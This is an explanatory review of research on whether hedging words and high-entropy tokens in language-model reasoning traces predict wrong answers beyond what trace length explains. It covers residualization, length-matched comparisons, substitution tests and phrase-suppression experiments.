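Residualizing means fitting a line that predicts the count from the length, then subtracting the prediction from the count. The residual is how many more or fewer of the words a trace contains than is usual for its length. A simpler correction is density, the count divided by the length. The table applies both to four invented traces, for which the fitted line predicts 5 uses of "maybe" per 1,000 tokens.

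| Answer | Length in tokens | Uses of "maybe" | Predicted uses | Residual | Uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1,000 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 6.0 |
| right | 2,000 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| wrong | 3,000 | 14 | 15 | −1 | 4.7 |
| wrong | 4,000 | 21 | 20 | +1 | 5.3 |

Both right answers contain fewer uses of "maybe" than either wrong one, so the raw count has an AUROC of 1. The residual and the density each have an AUROC of 0.5, so in this example the count predicts correctness only because it increases with length.

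The two corrections can disagree because density removes the effect of length only if hedging words are equally frequent in short and long traces. If the first 1,000 tokens of every trace contain no hedging words and the rest contain 5 per 1,000 tokens, density rises from 2.5 per 1,000 tokens in a 2,000-token trace to 3.75 in a 4,000-token trace.

### Hedging words in Qwen3-8B

Althoubi counted hedging expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 with thinking on. The count's AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after residualizing on length. In a separate comparison, the count had an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.611 for its density.

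The first comparison suggests that hedging words add no information beyond length. The second is less clear, because 0.611 is still well above guessing, although Althoubi describes dividing by length as destroying the signal. The remaining signal could be a leftover effect of length, as in the last example, or a real tendency to hedge more often in wrong answers. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* found such a tendency in reasoning models.

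The figure of 0.474 is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 500 problems produced more than one wrong answer, and a small departure from 0.5 could easily be chance. Residualizing can also distort the result, as it probably did for the chat model Gemma-3-12B, where the AUROC fell from 0.467 to 0.148. The likely reason is that this model's short solutions contain few hedging words, so most counts are zero, and not that extra hedging is strong evidence of a right answer. When a count is zero, subtracting the count predicted from length leaves the negative of that prediction, so these solutions are ranked in reverse order of length. Even a tiny slope has this effect, because AUROC depends only on order. Length has an AUROC of 0.893 in this model, so reversed length would score 0.107, which is not far from 0.148.

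Althoubi's combined score of six signals gave hedging almost no weight in most models. Althoubi takes this as independent evidence that hedging counts are only a proxy for length, but the weights are weak evidence about how the two relate, because agreement among repeated answers and a probe of the model's internal state dominated the score. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, length also had almost no weight (−0.015, against −0.029 for hedging). In Qwen3-32B with thinking on, hedging had a weight of 0.160 and length 0.218.

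Hedging words also differ from high-entropy tokens. Althoubi chose the words by meaning, whereas Devic and colleagues ranked tokens by average entropy. Althoubi's test is therefore most relevant to Devic and colleagues' fixed list of six words and their counts of "maybe" alone.

### A cause can look like a by-product

Two causal explanations fit these results. In one, indecision leads to forks, forks lead to extra text, and the extra text makes a wrong answer more likely, for instance by giving the model more chances to make a mistake. In the other, a hard question or an early error leads to both extra text and a wrong answer, and the extra text contains more of every common word simply because it is longer.

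Controlling for length makes the fork count useless for predicting errors under both diagrams. If forks lead to errors only by making the trace longer, comparing traces of equal length hides their effect. Similarly, if rain floods a town by raising the river, rainfall barely predicts flooding among days with the same river level, even though rain is the cause.

The test does count against a stronger version of the forking-token view, in which forks cause errors beyond those caused by the text they add. If that version were right, the number of forks would predict errors among traces of equal length. In Qwen3-8B, the number of hedging words apparently doesn't predict them.

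A useful reverse test would subtract from each trace's length the part that its fork count predicts. If forks cause the extra length, what remains should predict errors poorly. But if fork count and length are nearly interchangeable, each will appear to predict little once the other is removed. Althoubi's scores also pool answers to different problems, so removing length removes much of the effect of difficulty too.

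### Comparing traces of similar length

Braun and colleagues controlled for length by comparing answers of similar length instead of fitting a line. They ran three reasoning models on four benchmarks, sorted each model's answers to each benchmark into ten groups by token count, computed each signal's AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. The table shows each signal's AUROC before and after this matching.

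| Signal | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.678 → 0.523 |
| Number of different uncertainty words | 0.559 → 0.521 | 0.604 → 0.544 | 0.634 → 0.586 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.642 → 0.588 | 0.718 → 0.679 | 0.671 → 0.612 |
| Average token entropy | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 |

Length falls almost to the level of guessing, as expected. Uncertainty words lose much of their limited predictive value, which agrees with Althoubi's result, although some signal remains in Magistral. The uncertainty-word score counts each word once however often it appears, so it differs from Althoubi's count. When Braun and colleagues subtracted the number of different certainty words from this score, it became worse than guessing in all three models. Traces with more certainty words were, if anything, more likely to be wrong.

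Average entropy keeps nearly all its predictive power, so a model's token probabilities contain information about errors that length doesn't. This is the best evidence here that uncertainty at individual tokens matters independently of length, but it doesn't show that the number of forks matters. Average entropy can be high because forks are frequent or because the probabilities are more spread out at each one. The groups also mix questions of different difficulty, so harder questions may produce both higher entropy and more errors.

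How entropy changes over a trace may provide information that its average doesn't, since two traces with the same average can differ in whether the uncertainty settles before the end. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* found that the full uncertainty profile of a trace predicted correctness well on school mathematics problems. Braun and colleagues note that methods based on such profiles use classifiers trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which length does not require.

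Their own method measures how closely the model's internal state, at the marker that ends the reasoning, aligns with directions associated with words that express doubt. At matched lengths, this score had an AUROC of 0.663 to 0.676 in the three models. The words themselves were poor predictors, so a model can represent doubt internally even when its word choice doesn't reflect it.

### What happens at high-entropy tokens

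The forking-token view also requires that forks open new lines of reasoning. Most high-entropy tokens don't, if *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning* is right that fewer than 10% of them are planning tokens. To identify planning tokens without using entropy, the researchers took phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped them by meaning. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, assuming that phrases such as "let's try a different approach" recur across problems while calculations do not. Every token in these phrases counted as planning. Because the phrases came only from successful solutions, the method may miss some planning, especially the kind found in failed attempts.

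The same paper's training experiment also compared a reward for entropy, which made answers longer but not more accurate, with an emphasis on planning. One version of Qwen2.5-7B-Base received 20% more credit for planning tokens in right answers and a 20% smaller penalty for them in wrong ones. Average accuracy on the paper's six mathematics benchmarks was 34.5% with the entropy reward, 38.5% with ordinary GRPO and 42.2% with the emphasis on planning. However, the experiment measured accuracy over whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether planning tokens distinguish right traces from wrong ones.

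The substitution test in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* is a stricter check on whether a high-entropy token is a real fork. It has four steps:

1. Select the positions with the highest entropy in an answer.
2. At each position, replace the token with each of several likely alternatives.
3. Let the model write several continuations from each alternative.
4. Count the position as a fork if, for at least one alternative, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeds a set threshold.

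This excludes positions where the model is only choosing between near-synonyms, though the paper doesn't report what share of high-entropy positions these make up.

Some ordinary connecting words passed the test for forking tokens in a task of deciding whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. In a Qwen3-8B model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the most frequent forks included "but", "if" and "because". In one that first learned from worked explanations, they included "different", "not" and task terms such as "annual". A word like "but" can therefore change the answer, which length alone would not explain. But because the task has only two possible answers, a fork at "different" may just be the point where the model states its answer. The paper did not compare the number of verified forks in right and wrong answers, which would test the forking-token view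 better than counting words from a list.

### Suppressing and inserting phrases

An intervention can distinguish between the two causal diagrams. Removing forks should shorten traces if forks make them long, but should leave their length much the same if forks are a by-product of length.

Ozaki and colleagues came closest to this test. They had already linked words such as "maybe" to a high probability on the final answer. On multiple-choice questions, they told each model either to avoid or to use the five phrases with the strongest link, and measured accuracy and calibration. They measured confidence mainly by the probability of the chosen option, not by the confidence the model stated.

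When Ozaki and colleagues told models to avoid the phrases, the traces became considerably shorter. This fits the idea that such phrases lead to more text but doesn't prove it, because an instruction to avoid certain words may make a model write more tersely in general. The researchers chose the phrases for their link to answer probability, not for their entropy. They did not report whether traces with wrong answers shortened more than those with right ones, or whether length still predicted correctness afterwards.

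The effect on confidence is harder to interpret. The table gives the calibration error of the answer probability, where lower is better.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
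| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence, and that inserting them made the models more overconfident. But when the researchers told the models to use the phrases, calibration error fell in five of the seven. Telling models to use the phrases and telling them to avoid the phrases often had the same effect, so something else in the instructions may be responsible. It may be the mention of overconfidence in the prompt for avoiding the phrases. When the researchers left this out, Nemotron's error fell only to 0.404 instead of 0.334.

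The choice of phrases mattered somewhat, since avoiding randomly chosen phrases made calibration worse in all seven models and reduced accuracy by 2 to 47 percentage points. Ozaki and colleagues also tried lowering the phrases' probabilities without instructing the models to avoid them. A mild reduction improved calibration in several models and generally preserved accuracy, while a complete ban sometimes reduced accuracy sharply.

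The accuracy results are no clearer. Avoiding the five phrases raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in two. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose the most, from 27% to 50%, but its starting score was close to guessing, which is implausibly low for this model and suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B rose from 76% to 83%, but it scored exactly 100% on one of the five datasets, and its accuracy fell on three of the others. In two Llama models, which the researchers report as failures, accuracy fell under both instructions.

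The average probability that the models assigned to their chosen option was nearly the same across traces of different lengths, with or without the instructions. At least on these questions, the models were no less sure of their final answers after longer traces. However, they were overconfident throughout, so their probabilities may have been too uniformly high to show much of a relationship.

### Adding text without adding reasoning

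Braun and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning block while keeping the answer fixed. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with the block empty. They then filled the block with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and checked that the original answer was still the model's most likely one.

The experiment measured how scores computed from the model's output and internal state changed with length. It did not measure accuracy or stated confidence, because the answers stayed the same by design. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose, while averages, including average entropy, fell towards the low value of the predictable counting text. The score based on the internal state at the end of the reasoning changed modestly and then levelled off.

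A long trace is therefore not in itself a sign of doubt. Ranking traces by length as a confidence signal would put the 20,000-token version far below the original, although the model gives the same answer in both. The result is weaker evidence about natural traces, because counting contains no abandoned attempts or mistaken steps that could mislead the model. Feng and colleagues found that deleting such attempts and steps raises accuracy.

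The experiment also shows that averaging doesn't make a score independent of length. The density of hedging words depends on length too. A trace with 50 hedging words in 5,000 tokens has a density of 10 per 1,000. If the model adds 5,000 tokens of routine arithmetic with no hedging words, the density halves, even if the model's confidence hasn't changed.

Braun and colleagues also shifted the model's internal state towards a direction associated with doubt, either while it read the prompt or during part of its reasoning. In their examples, the model began to hesitate even over simple questions. This supports the first link in the forking-token view, that internal uncertainty leads to hesitant text. Measuring how much longer these traces become, and how often they end in a wrong answer, would test the remaining links.
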